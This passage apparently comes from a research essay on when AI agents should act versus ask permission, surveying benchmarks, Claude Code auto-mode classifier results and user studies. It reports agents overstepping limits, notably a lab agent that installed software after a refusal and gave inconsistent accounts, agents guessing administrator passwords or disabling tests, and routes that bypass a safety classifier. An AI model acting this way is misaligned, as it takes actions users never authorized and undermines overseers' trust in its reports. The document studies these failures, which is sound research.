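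The rule's weak point is the agent's estimate of *p*. Under the rule, the agent should act without asking only when *p* is greater than 1 − *c*/*H*, which is about 0.967 for the package and 0.993 for the administrator install. An agent that put the chance of approval for the package at 0.98 instead of 0.95 would wrongly install it without asking, but the mistake would be small, since acting would lose the user three minutes on average and asking would take two. To make the same mistake about the administrator install, the agent would have to believe that approval was almost certain when it was little better than even, and the mistake would waste nearly two hours of the user's time on average. So an agent can be somewhat inaccurate about small steps without doing much damage, but serious overconfidence about large ones wastes far more of the user's time.

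The rule also assumes that the user's answer shows what they would accept. If the user approves every prompt out of habit, asking takes two minutes and doesn't prevent any unwanted actions.

If the user is away and the agent would have to wait eight hours for a reply, *c* rises to 480 minutes, and the rule favours installing the software with administrator rights. Few users would be happy with that result. It arises partly because the rule leaves out the agent's other choices, such as finishing whatever it can and reporting that it couldn't read the scans. The agent can also send a question and carry on with other work, which keeps *c* low.

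A deeper objection is that a 95% chance of consent isn't consent. A defender of the strict view can accept the arithmetic and still say that it only shows when a question is worth the user's time. Agency law falls in between, because under it the agent could rely on its 95% estimate only if the estimate was based on something the user had said or done.

### Related theory

The act-or-ask rule is a simple case of what decision theorists call the value of information. A question is worth asking only if the answer might change what you do and the improvement would outweigh the trouble of asking. Researchers in AI theory have studied a more general version, the assistance game, in which a machine tries to satisfy a person's preferences without fully knowing them and learns about them from what the person says and does. While the machine is uncertain, it has a reason to let the person decide.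 As with the act-or-ask rule, that reason disappears if the machine becomes certain, even if it is wrong, and weakens if the person often chooses badly.

Most research on clarifying questions has dealt with missing facts rather than missing permission. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, score an agent on both asking too little and asking too much. Recall is the share of the gaps in a task that the agent's questions resolve, and precision is the share of its questions that address a real gap. The overall score, Ask-F1, is

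2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

An agent that resolves four of five gaps by asking 50 questions has a recall of 80% but a precision of only 8%, so it scores 14.5%. This scoring stops an agent from doing well by asking about everything. However, it weights every gap equally, whereas under the act-or-ask rule a question about administrator rights is worth much more than one about a column heading.

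### Mistaking something else for approval

The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode has to make a similar judgement. In tests that Anthropic published in March 2026, it missed 17% of 52 real cases of overreach, or about nine. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. In a second test, the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

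These results come from two stages. A fast filter, which Anthropic instructs to err towards blocking, gives a yes or no without reasoning. If it flags an action, the model considers the same material again with reasoning. The fast filter alone missed only 6.6% of the overreach, but it blocked 8.5% of the ordinary actions. If each block led to a two-minute question, people would spend more than 28 hours answering questions over the 10,000 actions with the filter alone, compared with 80 minutes with both stages. The real difference is smaller, because Claude usually finds another way to proceed after a block. Whether the time saved justifies missing more overreach depends on how often agents overreach and how much harm they do, and the two tests don't measure either.

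In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but was wrong about consent. It had found something in the conversation that resembled approval and hadn't checked whether that approval covered the action. For example, a user had said "Clean up the PR", meaning a set of proposed code changes, and the classifier took this to cover a force-push. In other cases the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated that approval as standing permission. In the rule's terms, its estimate of *H* was about right and its estimate of *p* was too high. The engineers tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change that did more good than harm.

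The same mistake could happen with the invoices. The user approves one recognition package, it reads the scans badly, and the agent installs a second package from a different source because the user "approved the installation". The user agreed only to the first package, perhaps after looking it up, and has never heard of the second.

Auto mode did much worse on deliberately ambiguous requests. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 prompts in which the user's aim was clear but the target, the scope of the action or the level of risk was not. Auto mode failed to stop 81% of the actions that went too far. The researchers say this doesn't contradict Anthropic's figure, because the requests were very different. Auto mode also blocked nearly a third of the safe actions that reached the classifier. *SteerBench-Work* (2026), another benchmark of such decisions,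 notes that stopping may have been defensible in those cases, since the authorization was unclear.

Part of the 81% came from actions that never reached the classifier. When the usual command for a job was missing, agents tended to get the same effect by editing project files, which auto mode allows without review. An agent that replaces a missing tool with its own method can therefore bypass a check that the original tool would have faced, even without intending to.

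### The Cincinnati case

*Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) reconstructs a failure of this kind from the logs of a research laboratory at the University of Cincinnati. The laboratory used six AI agents. The main one ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, handled daily operations and had unrestricted shell access. Another, running on Claude Opus 4.6, reviewed its work.

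The main agent had conflicting instructions. Its guidelines told it to ask first about "anything you're uncertain about", but also said, "Be resourceful before asking. Try to figure it out." No rule established which instruction took priority, and none mentioned installing software.

Six hours before the incident, the head of the laboratory showed both agents a new command-line tool. The main agent recommended installing it immediately. The reviewing agent objected that nobody had examined its security or shown that the laboratory needed it, and the head agreed to postpone the installation. The reviewing agent then messaged the main agent not to go ahead, and the main agent acknowledged the message. But the decision existed only in that message, and nothing in the system would have stopped the main agent from installing the tool anyway.

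Later, the head forwarded a social media thread about the same tool for discussion and asked the agent whether it had any insights from the day. The agent replied that the laboratory's systems were brittle, citing real faults from that day, and that the tool was the solution. The head answered "continué", which in the head's usual mix of Spanish and English meant "keep talking". The agent took it as permission to install the tool. It said it would proceed "with your approval" and ran the first installation command in the same turn.

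The first attempt failed. The second installed 107 skills, which are add-ons that give an agent new abilities, and overwrote the register of the laboratory's own 17. The agent then installed a related program for the whole machine and tried to install Google's cloud software with administrator rights, but the system blocked it. Twelve minutes after forwarding the thread, the head noticed, asked what the agent was installing and told it to stop, which it did.

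About 18 hours after the incident, the reviewing agent found the machine-wide program during a routine review and removed it, but didn't notice the 107 skills or the overwritten register. Those were found only in a full examination three days after the incident. The laboratory's original skills were still on the disk, but the register no longer listed them.

Under the act-or-ask rule, the agent should have asked. The head had decided against this installation six hours earlier, so *p* should have been low. Even if the agent had put *p* at one half and the clean-up had taken only an hour, the expected clean-up time from acting would have been 30 minutes, while the head, who was already talking with the agent, could have answered a question in seconds. Cuadros and Maiga accept that "continué" was ambiguous because it came straight after the agent's recommendation, but this was a good reason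 to ask.

The agent should also have reconsidered at each step. A person who agrees to an add-on inside a project hasn't agreed to a change to the whole machine, let alone to the use of administrator rights. The steps differed in how likely the user was to approve them and how much harm they could do, but the agent treated each failure as a technical problem to get past.

The agent's own accounts do little to explain why it acted. It first told the reviewing agent that an installation had failed because a component was missing. When the head later questioned it, it said that it had breached an instruction and that the tool's benefits had seemed to invalidate the order to stand down. Cuadros and Maiga treat this second account as a story the model generated afterwards, not as a view of what had happened inside it. The difference between the two accounts supports Anthropic's decision to hide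 an agent's messages from its classifier. When Anthropic's engineers included those messages along with the results of tool calls, the classifier got worse at catching overreach.

A single case can show that a deployed agent is capable of this mistake, even after acknowledging a refusal, and that a routine review can miss most of what the agent installed. It can't show how often this happens or whether other models would do the same. It also can't show that the forwarded thread caused the installation, since the agent had already wanted the tool earlier that day and had the access to install it. The logs recorded nothing comparable in the previous two weeks or so, but that period is too short to establish a rate. Because Cuadros built and ran the system and took part in the incident, the paper relies mainly on logs for its facts.

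### Whether agents ask

Experiments with unclear requests give a better idea of how common such guesses are. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which shares several researchers with the test of ambiguous requests above, used 69 routine jobs in running software systems, such as deleting an old branch or restarting a service. The researchers wrote each request in 32 versions, varying how clearly it stated the action, how precisely it identified the target and how far a mistake could spread, while keeping the environment and the correct action the same. They then tested five combinations of model and product with approval prompts switched off.

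When the agents acted, they acted on the wrong thing or went too far in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, depending on the combination. Most of these errors came from unclear targets. When the request named the target exactly, 68% of the runs in which an agent acted were fully correct, compared with only 9% when the request used a vague phrase such as "the old one". The agents usually picked a plausible candidate and went ahead.

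Agents acted almost as often when a mistake would have affected a shared or live system (64.0% of runs) as when it would have been contained (65.5%). Under the act-or-ask rule, raising *H* should make an agent ask much more often. This is a fairly weak test because it compared only two levels of potential harm, but the difference was small for all five combinations.

Ji and colleagues suggest that agents ask when there is a definite fact to ask for. An agent that can see four old branches can ask which one the user means, but knowing that a mistake would be serious doesn't give it a particular question to ask. If Ji and colleagues are right, agents may be especially unlikely to ask when they lack a tool. The invoice user has said exactly which files to read and what to produce, so no fact about the task is missing, and the agent would have to notice that it lacks permission.

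How often agents asked questions also depended heavily on the model and the product. DeepSeek-v4 asked in 1.7% of runs, while Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 38% or 45%, depending on the product. OpenAI's Codex-5.1-mini asked in 32% of runs in Codex, OpenAI's own product, but in only 10.5% in OpenCode, an open alternative. The researchers suspect that Codex makes asking easier by offering it as an explicit action.

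Larger models have trouble too. Trinh and colleagues removed or obscured several pieces of essential information in each of 300 programming and database tasks, and gave the agents a tool for asking a simulated person. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 91% of the database tasks when it had all the information, but 39% when it had to decide what to ask. On the programming tasks, its completion rate fell from 69% to 9%, and none of the four models tested resolved half of the gaps. The GPT models asked few questions and acted on their assumptions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro asked more on the database tasks but often about the wrong thing. These companies have since released newer models, so the exact figures may be out of date.

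Many of the gaps became visible only once the agent had started work. When the researchers let Claude Opus 4.6 read the database tasks and ask questions, but not explore the databases, it resolved 11% of the gaps instead of 61%. Agents often discover missing tools only after starting work, too. For example, an agent may not know that the invoices are scans until it opens one. A product that encourages questions only at the start would therefore miss many of the questions the agent needs to ask.

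Telling a model to ask about incomplete requests sometimes helps. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested older models on a mix of complete and incomplete programming requests. When the instructions merely allowed questions, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask about 44% of the incomplete requests. When the instructions said that questions were critical to success, it failed to ask about 18%, and it asked needlessly about only 3% of the complete requests. But Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any instructions, and Llama 3.1 70B asked about almost everything when encouraged to ask.

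The user also has to be able to answer the question. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that one model wasted questions on technical details that users were unlikely to know, while the Claude Sonnet models explored the code first and asked about the behaviour the user wanted. *Asking What Matters* (2026) also studies what makes a question answerable. The accounts clerk can say whether the employer allows new software and whether the invoices may leave the computer, but an agent should not ask the clerk to choose between two recognition libraries.

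### When the missing thing is a package

*Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that resembles the invoice example. It took software repairs that agents could complete and added obstacles, such as a read-only folder or a missing package that the agent could not download. For each obstacle, it defined the point at which the agent had seen enough to know that it needed outside help. Agents reached that point in 98.6% of the runs where they needed help, usually within a few steps, but in about a third of these runs they carried on until they had used up their limit of 80 steps.

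Some agents also tried things nobody had authorized, such as guessing an administrator's password or disabling the tests they had to pass. Every such attempt that the researchers detected came after the agent had enough evidence to stop.

The researchers then gave the agents a tool for handing the problem to a person and told them that stopping was acceptable. The share of runs that used up the limit fell from 34.0% to 6.7%, and the share with an unauthorized attempt after that point fell from 3.89% to 0.68%. The problem seems to arise partly because agents lack an approved way to stop. The tool made almost no difference to one small model, which rarely used it.

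Chen and colleagues also build a judgement about authority into the benchmark by requiring the agent to try to install or download a missing package before asking for help. An agent that asked as soon as it found the package missing would count as having given up too early. The requirement is reasonable for a package that the project already uses, and it fits Claude Code's exception for declared packages. But training an agent to score well on this test would also teach it to try installation first, and it might then do the same in an office where the user had never chosen the package.

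### Improving the estimate

Training can make agents better at asking. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a fairly small model for resolving gaps with relevant questions. It asked better questions and completed more tasks, and the gains carried over between programming and database work. Such training is less certain to teach a model when it needs permission. In their tasks, an agent that doesn't ask usually fails, so the training signal is clear. But an agent that installs an unwanted package may still produce a perfect spreadsheet, and a reward based on the spreadsheet wouldn't penalize the installation.

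Another approach is to state in the request what the user consents to, so the agent has less to estimate. Qu and colleagues wrote 76 requests in two versions, identical except that one included such a statement. Claude Code running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 overreached in 3.9% of cases with the statement and 15.8% without it. The effect can be much smaller, however. With GLM-4.6, removing the statement raised the rate by 17.1 percentage points on these 76 requests but by only 2.6 points on a broader set of 500. The rate also depended on the product running the model. On the broader set, Sonnet 4.6 overreached in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code with auto mode's checks switched off, and in 1.1% in OpenHands, an open product that asks before continuing.

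For the invoices, the user could write, "You may install free software in this folder, but keep the scans on this computer." The agent would then not have to guess whether it may install the package or use the online service. It would still have to recognize that this permission doesn't cover a program requiring administrator rights, because installing it would affect more than the folder.

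## Whether building a tool differs from taking any other step

If the machine already has a text-recognition program, an agent could read the 40 invoices by running 40 separate commands or by writing a short script that runs the same command on each invoice. A user who would accept the commands has little reason to require separate permission for the script, unless it matters that someone could run it again later.

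### The reach argument

One can state the case for "no difference" precisely. Let *T* be the set of offered tools, and let the agent's reach, *R*(*T*), be everything it can bring about by combining those tools. If *s* is a script that only combines tools in *T*, then

*R*(*T* ∪ {*s*}) = *R*(*T*).

Whenever the agent would run the script *s*, it could instead run its commands one at a time and get the same result. The script therefore gives the agent no new power, and whoever authorized the agent to use the shell also authorized the script.

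The equation is correct, but the last step is wrong because permission is not the same as authority. The same shell can delete all 40 invoices, and nobody thinks that providing the shell authorized the agent to do that. A weaker conclusion does follow, which is that if the user has authorized certain steps, on certain files and in a certain order, the agent needs no further authority to write those steps as a script. At the company that deliberately left out text recognition, the script is unauthorized because the company doesn't want the agent to read scans at all, whether by running a script or by typing the commands one by one.

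The mention of order matters because a user can authorize two steps separately without authorizing them together. Surapani and colleagues point out that agents can combine tools across organisational and trust boundaries, and they list limiting the combined effects among the main unsolved problems in agent authorization. An agent may be allowed to read customers' invoices and to send email without being allowed to email the invoices to anyone. But this is true whether the agent uses a script or two ordinary commands, so it doesn't show that building a tool differs from taking any other step.

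The argument works less well when the shell has internet access. Downloading a package is then also a combination of offered tools, so the agent's reach already includes every public package, and the argument no longer distinguishes a ten-line script from a stranger's software. To avoid this, a defender of the argument has to measure reach from a fixed starting point: the code already on the machine, the access rights the agent already holds, the network destinations the task already involves, and the time until the task ends. A step adds to the agent's reach if it goes beyond any of these. The options in the invoice example then compare as follows.

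| Option | Outside code | New access rights | New network destination | Runs after the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throwaway script using a program already there | No | No | No | No |
| Throwaway script sending scans to an online service | No | No | Yes | No |
| Declared package | Yes, but the project chose it | No | Only for the download | No |
| Undeclared package | Yes | No | Only for the download | No |
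| System-wide software with administrator rights | Yes | Yes | Only for the download | Possibly |
| Second agent | No | No, if it has the same tools | No | No |
| Scheduled helper | No | No | No | Yes |

If every answer in a row is no, the script raises only the questions that its individual commands already raise. It could still be unacceptable, since a script that deleted the scans would get the same answers. A yes means that the agent is adding something that authority for the ordinary steps of the task doesn't automatically cover.

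Treating outside code as a separate category needs some justification. A capable model might write a small text-recognition program itself. By this test, that would add nothing to its reach, even if the program did exactly what a package does. The difference is that a package also contains whatever else a stranger put in it. The agent's own program may be bad, but nobody outside the task could have added anything to it.

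The second agent passes this test easily, but agency law and OpenAI's Model Spec both require an agent to have authority before it delegates work. Those rules are partly about who controls the work and who is responsible for it, and a test based on reach doesn't measure either.

### Persistence, speed and readability

Someone who thinks building is different can accept the equation but argue that reach leaves out what matters. A tool may outlast the task, and people or agents may then reuse it for work it wasn't made for. It may also act faster than anyone can review, or be harder to read than the step it replaces.

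Only some built tools persist. An agent can delete a throwaway script and leave nothing behind, while an ordinary command can permanently change a setting. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, argues that a mistake made while answering one request disappears afterwards, whereas a corrupted skill, or add-on, in a shared library spreads. This distinction suits wrong answers but fits agents less well, because an agent can do lasting damage within one request, such as deleting the only copy of a file.

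A script's speed is a concern when a person approves each command. Surapani and colleagues want systems to decide authorization each time an agent uses a tool, instead of relying on one broad grant at the start. Running a script counts as one use, however many files it changes, so the user has one chance to notice a misplaced decimal point instead of 40. But one ordinary shell command can also change every file in a folder. The problem comes from working in batches, whether or not the agent saves the commands as a tool. The agent can reduce it by trying the script on one invoice first.

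A script can be easier to read than the steps it replaces. A programmer can check a ten-line loop more easily than 40 commands, and the loop stays the same the next time it runs. A skill is less predictable. Pirch and colleagues explain that a skill usually only describes how to reach a goal, so the same skill can lead to different tool calls depending on the model and the context. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey of skill libraries that change over time, still counts as a benefit that people can inspect what an agent has stored. Inspection is little help to the accounts clerk, who can't read the script or the commands.

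The remaining difference is that a tool can be reused if it persists. This is the best reason to treat building some tools differently from taking other steps, because whoever runs the tool later may know nothing about the task it was made for.

### Reusing tools that agents write

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested what happens when agents keep their tools. They wrote 25 cases, each based on a different type of software weakness, and gave every agent two similar tasks in a row. The first was harmless, such as unpacking an archive into a folder, and the agent could save a tool for it. The second carried a risk, such as an archive containing a file path that pointed outside the folder. A language model then judged whether the agent had handled the second task safely.

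On average across eight models, 65.5% of the second tasks were unsafe, ranging from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% for GPT-4o. The paper's introduction gives a figure of over 76%, and *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* repeats it, but no model exceeded 76% in the detailed results.

The average combines two kinds of failure. In 34.5% of cases, the saved tool itself was faulty. In another 31%, the tool was sound, but the agent used it without a check that the new task needed, which could happen just as easily with a tool the agent had been offered. The results also don't include agents that did the second task without a saved tool, so they can't show how much of the danger came from building. And because Shao and colleagues designed every case around a known weakness, the rates would probably be lower in everyday work.

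In one of the paper's examples of the danger of reuse, an agent built a tool to find personal details in customer data, using a fixed list that included names and phone numbers. When the agent later used it on medical records, the tool left in ages and postal codes that could identify patients. The tool may have been adequate for the first job. If the invoice agent keeps its script, a similar problem could arise when someone uses the script on invoices in another currency or with a different date format.

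Agents also write flawed tools when the tools are meant to improve safety. A different team from TEAL's, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), built a system whose agents write programs to detect unsafe actions, described in *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety*. The researchers had a language model check the new programs for ten common classes of software weakness. With DeepSeek and GPT-4o, an average of more than 20% of the programs had a flaw, and the figure was 50% for one combination of model and subject.

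A separate auditing agent then reviewed the programs and sent the unsafe ones back for repair. In the worst DeepSeek group, the share of programs with flaws fell from 44.8% to 8.2%. Human reviewers might have counted differently, but the drop is large enough to suggest that it is worth checking a tool before keeping it. The result also suggests an advantage of building tools, because a reviewer can check a saved tool before anyone uses it again.

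A stored procedure, or skill, can cause trouble even if it has no flaw. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, compared agents with and without harmless skills, using five models and three benchmarks. The skills raised accuracy on ordinary tasks by 10.3 percentage points, and they raised the share of runs with an unsafe action on harmful requests by the same amount. In one example, an agent without skills refused to microwave a phone. With a skill that gave general guidance on such tasks, it recognized the danger but turned the microwave on anyway.

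When Zhang and colleagues refined the skills over 100 rounds, using feedback only from harmless tasks, accuracy rose by another 9.6 points, and the share of harmful requests that led to an unsafe action rose by another 4.9 points. Skills written by human experts had a similar effect to those drawn from the agents' own work, which suggests that the danger comes from supplying a useful procedure, whoever wrote it. The invoice user isn't asking for anything harmful, so these results have little bearing on that task. They matter more if the agent keeps its invoice reader where other people can use it.

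Researchers have proposed several ways to limit reuse. *SkillHarness* (2026) gives each stored skill a boundary that sets out when an agent may safely use it. Shao and colleagues suggest scanning a tool before storing it and having a model check it again in each new setting, though they didn't test this. Zhang and colleagues tested checking each action just before it runs. This reduced the share of runs with unsafe actions by 23.8 to 46.2 percentage points, depending on the benchmark, and the agents still did better on ordinary tasks than they had without skills.

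### Invented package names

An agent that installs an undeclared package often has to supply the name from memory, and language models sometimes invent names. If no package has the invented name, the installation fails and does little harm. But an attacker may already have published malicious software under that name, which the agent would then install.

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024; published at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2025) was the first large study of this problem. Sixteen models wrote 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code from prompts based on questions on a programmers' forum and descriptions of popular packages. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models and 21.7% of those named by open-source models didn't exist. The models invented 205,474 different names in all.

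An attacker can exploit an invented package name more easily if models keep repeating it. According to IT Brew's *Why software developers need to watch out for package hallucinations* (2025), the researchers took 500 of the prompts that had produced invented names and reran each one ten times, and 43% of the names came back every time. Willison's *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* describes an earlier experiment by Bar Lanyado, who published a harmless package under a name that models kept inventing. It had 30,000 downloads in three months, though it's unclear how many resulted from a model's advice.

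The most recent figures are lower for open models and about the same for commercial ones. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, ran the same prompts on five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2, and checked the package names they gave against the live registries in November 2026. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the names didn't exist when the models gave them. All five models invented the same 104 names, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several companies' models.

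Small models still do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, some of them very small, and found that they invented 24.7% of their Python package names. The figure fell to 11.5% when the models received relevant material retrieved by a search.

Attackers rarely seem to register these names. Churilov found that people had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names (1.1%) within about six months. If the models suggest registered names as often as the other invented ones, roughly one in 2,000 package names they suggest would be an invention that someone has since registered. Only one of the 25 is known to have carried malware, although Churilov didn't inspect the contents of most of them. The models also suggested at least 23 names under which registries had hosted malware before removing it.

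These studies measured code that models wrote for a person to run. An agent that first looks packages up in a registry might invent far fewer names, but Churilov didn't test such agents. Spracklen and colleagues warn that a package's presence in a registry isn't evidence that it is safe, since it shows only that somebody has published something under that name. When an agent installs packages itself, a programmer also loses the chance to notice an unfamiliar name beforehand.

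### Why a declared package is different

Claude Code's exception for declared packages makes sense for two reasons. Someone responsible for the project has already chosen these packages, so installing one on another machine doesn't require the project's members to trust anyone new. The agent also takes the package's name from the dependency file, so it has no need to make one up.

The exception applies only if a person chose the package. If the agent adds a package to the file and then installs it as "declared", no person has chosen it. A person's choice can also go out of date. Unless the file specifies an exact version, the agent may install a release that came out long after anyone last looked at the package, which could contain new faults or malicious code.

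Most undeclared packages are harmless, and a well-known recognition library may be safer than an obscure declared one. The agent could inspect the code before installing it, but the evidence for relying on that inspection is poor. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of eight popular open-source projects, producing 371 samples, and asked agents to turn them into tools. Even the most cautious of six models refused only 7.28% of the time. When explicitly told to assess each project's safety, that model refused 69% of the time, but it still accepted nearly a third of the malicious samples. Newer models may do better, but for now a choice by someone who knows the project is a better reason to install a package than the agent's own inspection.

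### Add-on skills

An agent can look for a ready-made skill instead of a package. A skill can contain both code for the agent to run and instructions for it to follow, so a malicious author can cause harm through either.

In *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 31,132 skills from two public marketplaces in December 2025. Their software flagged 26.1% of them, and they put the true share between 23% and 30%. Skills that included scripts had about twice the odds of being flagged as those with only instructions. The flags include careless programming and merely risky features as well as malice, because the software couldn't tell them apart. A legitimate tool for testing a company's security could also be flagged. About 5.2% of the skills had features that the researchers thought strongly suggested malice.

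Confirmed malicious skills were much rarer in a second study with the same first author. For *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 98,380 skills from the same two sites in January 2026. An automated scan flagged 4,287 as suspicious, and the researchers ran these in isolated containers with fake passwords as bait. After reviewing the results by hand, they confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the total. One person or group was responsible for more than half of these, and the sites removed all 157 after the researchers reported them. The true number may be higher, since the researchers didn't run the skills that the scan didn't flag.

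The risk depends heavily on the registry. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a Cisco report that attackers had planted more than 800 malicious skills in the ClawHub registry, roughly 20% of its skills. According to *SkillProbe* (2026), ClawHub now scans skills for known malware and suspicious instructions, but only after publication. An agent that picks a skill because its description fits the task has no information about the registry's safety unless someone has supplied it.

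Asking the user first doesn't remove this risk. Liu and colleagues describe a "consent gap" between what a user approves and what a skill does. The user approves the skill once, usually based on its name and description, and it can then read files, download more code and contact other computers without further prompts. Approving a script is better, because the user could at least show the full script to a colleague before it runs.

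A skill without malicious code can also lead an agent to exceed the request. *OpenSkillRisk* (2026), a benchmark of risky skills from public sources, includes skills that are acceptable when the user has set clear limits but dangerous when the agent trusts the skill and goes further than the user asked. Suppose the clerk approves a skill for reading invoices, and its instructions include scheduling a nightly job. The agent would still need the clerk's consent for the job, because the skill's author isn't one of the agent's principals.

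## Where users and developers draw the line

All three views make assumptions about users. The implied-authority view works best if users would mostly accept the means an agent chooses for them. The permissive view works best if users care little about what happens inside a workspace as long as nothing leaves it. Researchers have checked such assumptions by surveying people about what they would allow and by recording what people approve when an agent asks. People are generally stricter in surveys than when they respond to an agent's requests.

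### What software practitioners say

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents, then surveyed 115 people. Eight respondents had not noticed agents asking for permission, so only the other 107 answered the questions about permissions.

Many of these questions asked what made respondents more or less likely to grant a request, compared with other requests. Nearly all (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access, 82.2% were more willing when the agent worked in a controlled or isolated environment, and 81.3% were more willing when its access had clear limits. These answers fit the permissive view well. But 67.3% were less willing to grant a request that didn't match the task, and a mismatch shouldn't matter if people care only about the boundary.

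Most respondents also said they would never grant access to sensitive data (61.7%) or root or sudo access, meaning administrator rights (56.1%). So the chance that a randomly chosen respondent would approve an agent's request for administrator rights is at most 44%. Under the act-or-ask rule, that is too low to justify going ahead without asking when the action would take long to undo.

The survey's closest answers to the invoice example are as follows.

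| Option | Closest answer |
|---|---|
| Throwaway script using a program already there | 81.3% were readier to grant access with clear limits |
| Throwaway script sending scans to an online service | 61.7% would never grant access to sensitive data |
| Declared or undeclared package | No percentage, but package installation worried some interviewees |
| System-wide software with administrator rights | 56.1% would never grant root or sudo access |
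| Second agent | None |
| Scheduled helper | 67.3% were less ready to grant a request that didn't fit the task |

Someone who would never show an agent sensitive data presumably wouldn't give it the invoices. One interviewee said they decided before starting a task whether the project was safe to share, and worried less about what the agent did if it seemed safe. Others still cared where their data went, so giving an agent the invoices doesn't necessarily mean it may send them to another company.

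The interviews bear more directly on building new capabilities. One person would be "very, very extremely careful" about letting an agent install drivers or change system settings, and would probably make the change by hand. Another didn't want an agent to update anything on the machine or in the project's local environment, which would seem to rule out even a declared package. The same person had found that an agent with full permission sometimes created extra files and edited the project's introductory document without being asked. A third gave an agent access to a whole workspace to change one project, and it also changed others. Salerno and colleagues conclude that an agent can stay inside its permissions and still go beyond what the user intended.

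Salerno and colleagues recruited unpaid volunteers through their own contacts, online communities and social media, so people with strong opinions about permissions may be overrepresented. More than half of the survey respondents worked in Sweden or Brazil, and all were software practitioners, who may see a new package very differently from an accounts clerk. The 81.3% figure is the share who were more willing to grant bounded access than other access. It doesn't measure how many would grant bounded access, let alone how many would want the agent to go ahead without asking.

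### What nobody seems to have asked

No published study seems to have directly surveyed people on whether an agent may write a tool, install a package or leave a helper running without permission. The closest is *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 on how often they approve seven types of action without close review. The survey covers developers' habits when a prompt appears, not their views on which actions should need one.

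Their respondents did say why they step in while an agent is working. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or had changed more than they requested (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. An agent that builds an elaborate invoice system when asked for a spreadsheet gives users two of the three main reasons to stop it, even if nothing it builds is dangerous. This counts against a purely risk-based rule, under which a harmless addition needs no permission.

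Wu and colleagues also asked respondents how independently they let agents work in 11 kinds of activity, such as testing and planning. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in the answers, and differences between activities for only 2.1%. The remaining 70.3% could include measurement error and individual developers treating activities differently. Because the kind of work is a poor guide to how much freedom a particular user would give an agent, an agent that imagines an average user, as OpenAI advises, may misjudge the user it is working for.

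Users seldom write down their preferences. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) cites a study of 2,303 instruction files for coding agents, only 14.8% of which mentioned security. An agent will therefore often find no written rule about packages, and this is poor evidence that the user doesn't mind.

It is also hard to say how often the question arises. According to *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025), agents added a new dependency in 1.3% of the code changes they submitted. That figure covers packages meant to stay in the project, so it leaves out any that an agent installs for one job without changing the dependency file.

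### What people approve

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% it reported in March. The high rate could reflect carelessness, but a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of prompts if 97 of every 100 were for harmless commands. Testing whether users read the prompts requires showing them one they clearly ought to refuse.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in an environment made for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

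Testers approved 800 commands that the classifier blocked, and refused only six that it allowed. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. The classifier's rate didn't change with the length of the session.

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. If 47.7% of Anthropic's testers had also read carefully, and only those testers had refused dangerous commands, they would still have missed more than 70% of those commands. Either far fewer people read carefully than say they do, or careful reading isn't enough to recognize a dangerous command. The two groups differed, though, and the testers had less reason to be careful because the code wasn't theirs.

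Anthropic was testing its own product, and it reported the result in an article announcing that auto mode would become the default. Moderate bias in the set-up probably wouldn't reverse a gap as wide as the one between 13.6% and 89%, but the result concerns plainly dangerous commands, not less obvious cases such as an unfamiliar package with a sensible name. The classifier's earlier misses on real overreach came mostly from misjudging consent, so the 89% is weak evidence of how well it would recognize a tool the user didn't want.

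Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, all from accounts that had opted in to such use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. The agent did harm at least as severe as deleting rows from a live database, without the user explicitly asking for it, in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

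These percentages apply to flagged sessions, so the rates in ordinary use could be far lower. Anthropic also didn't assign users to a mode, and people who approve commands by hand may do different work from those who switched to auto mode. The comparison makes it hard to believe that manual approval gives much extra protection, but it can't show that changing the mode would cut harm by more than half.

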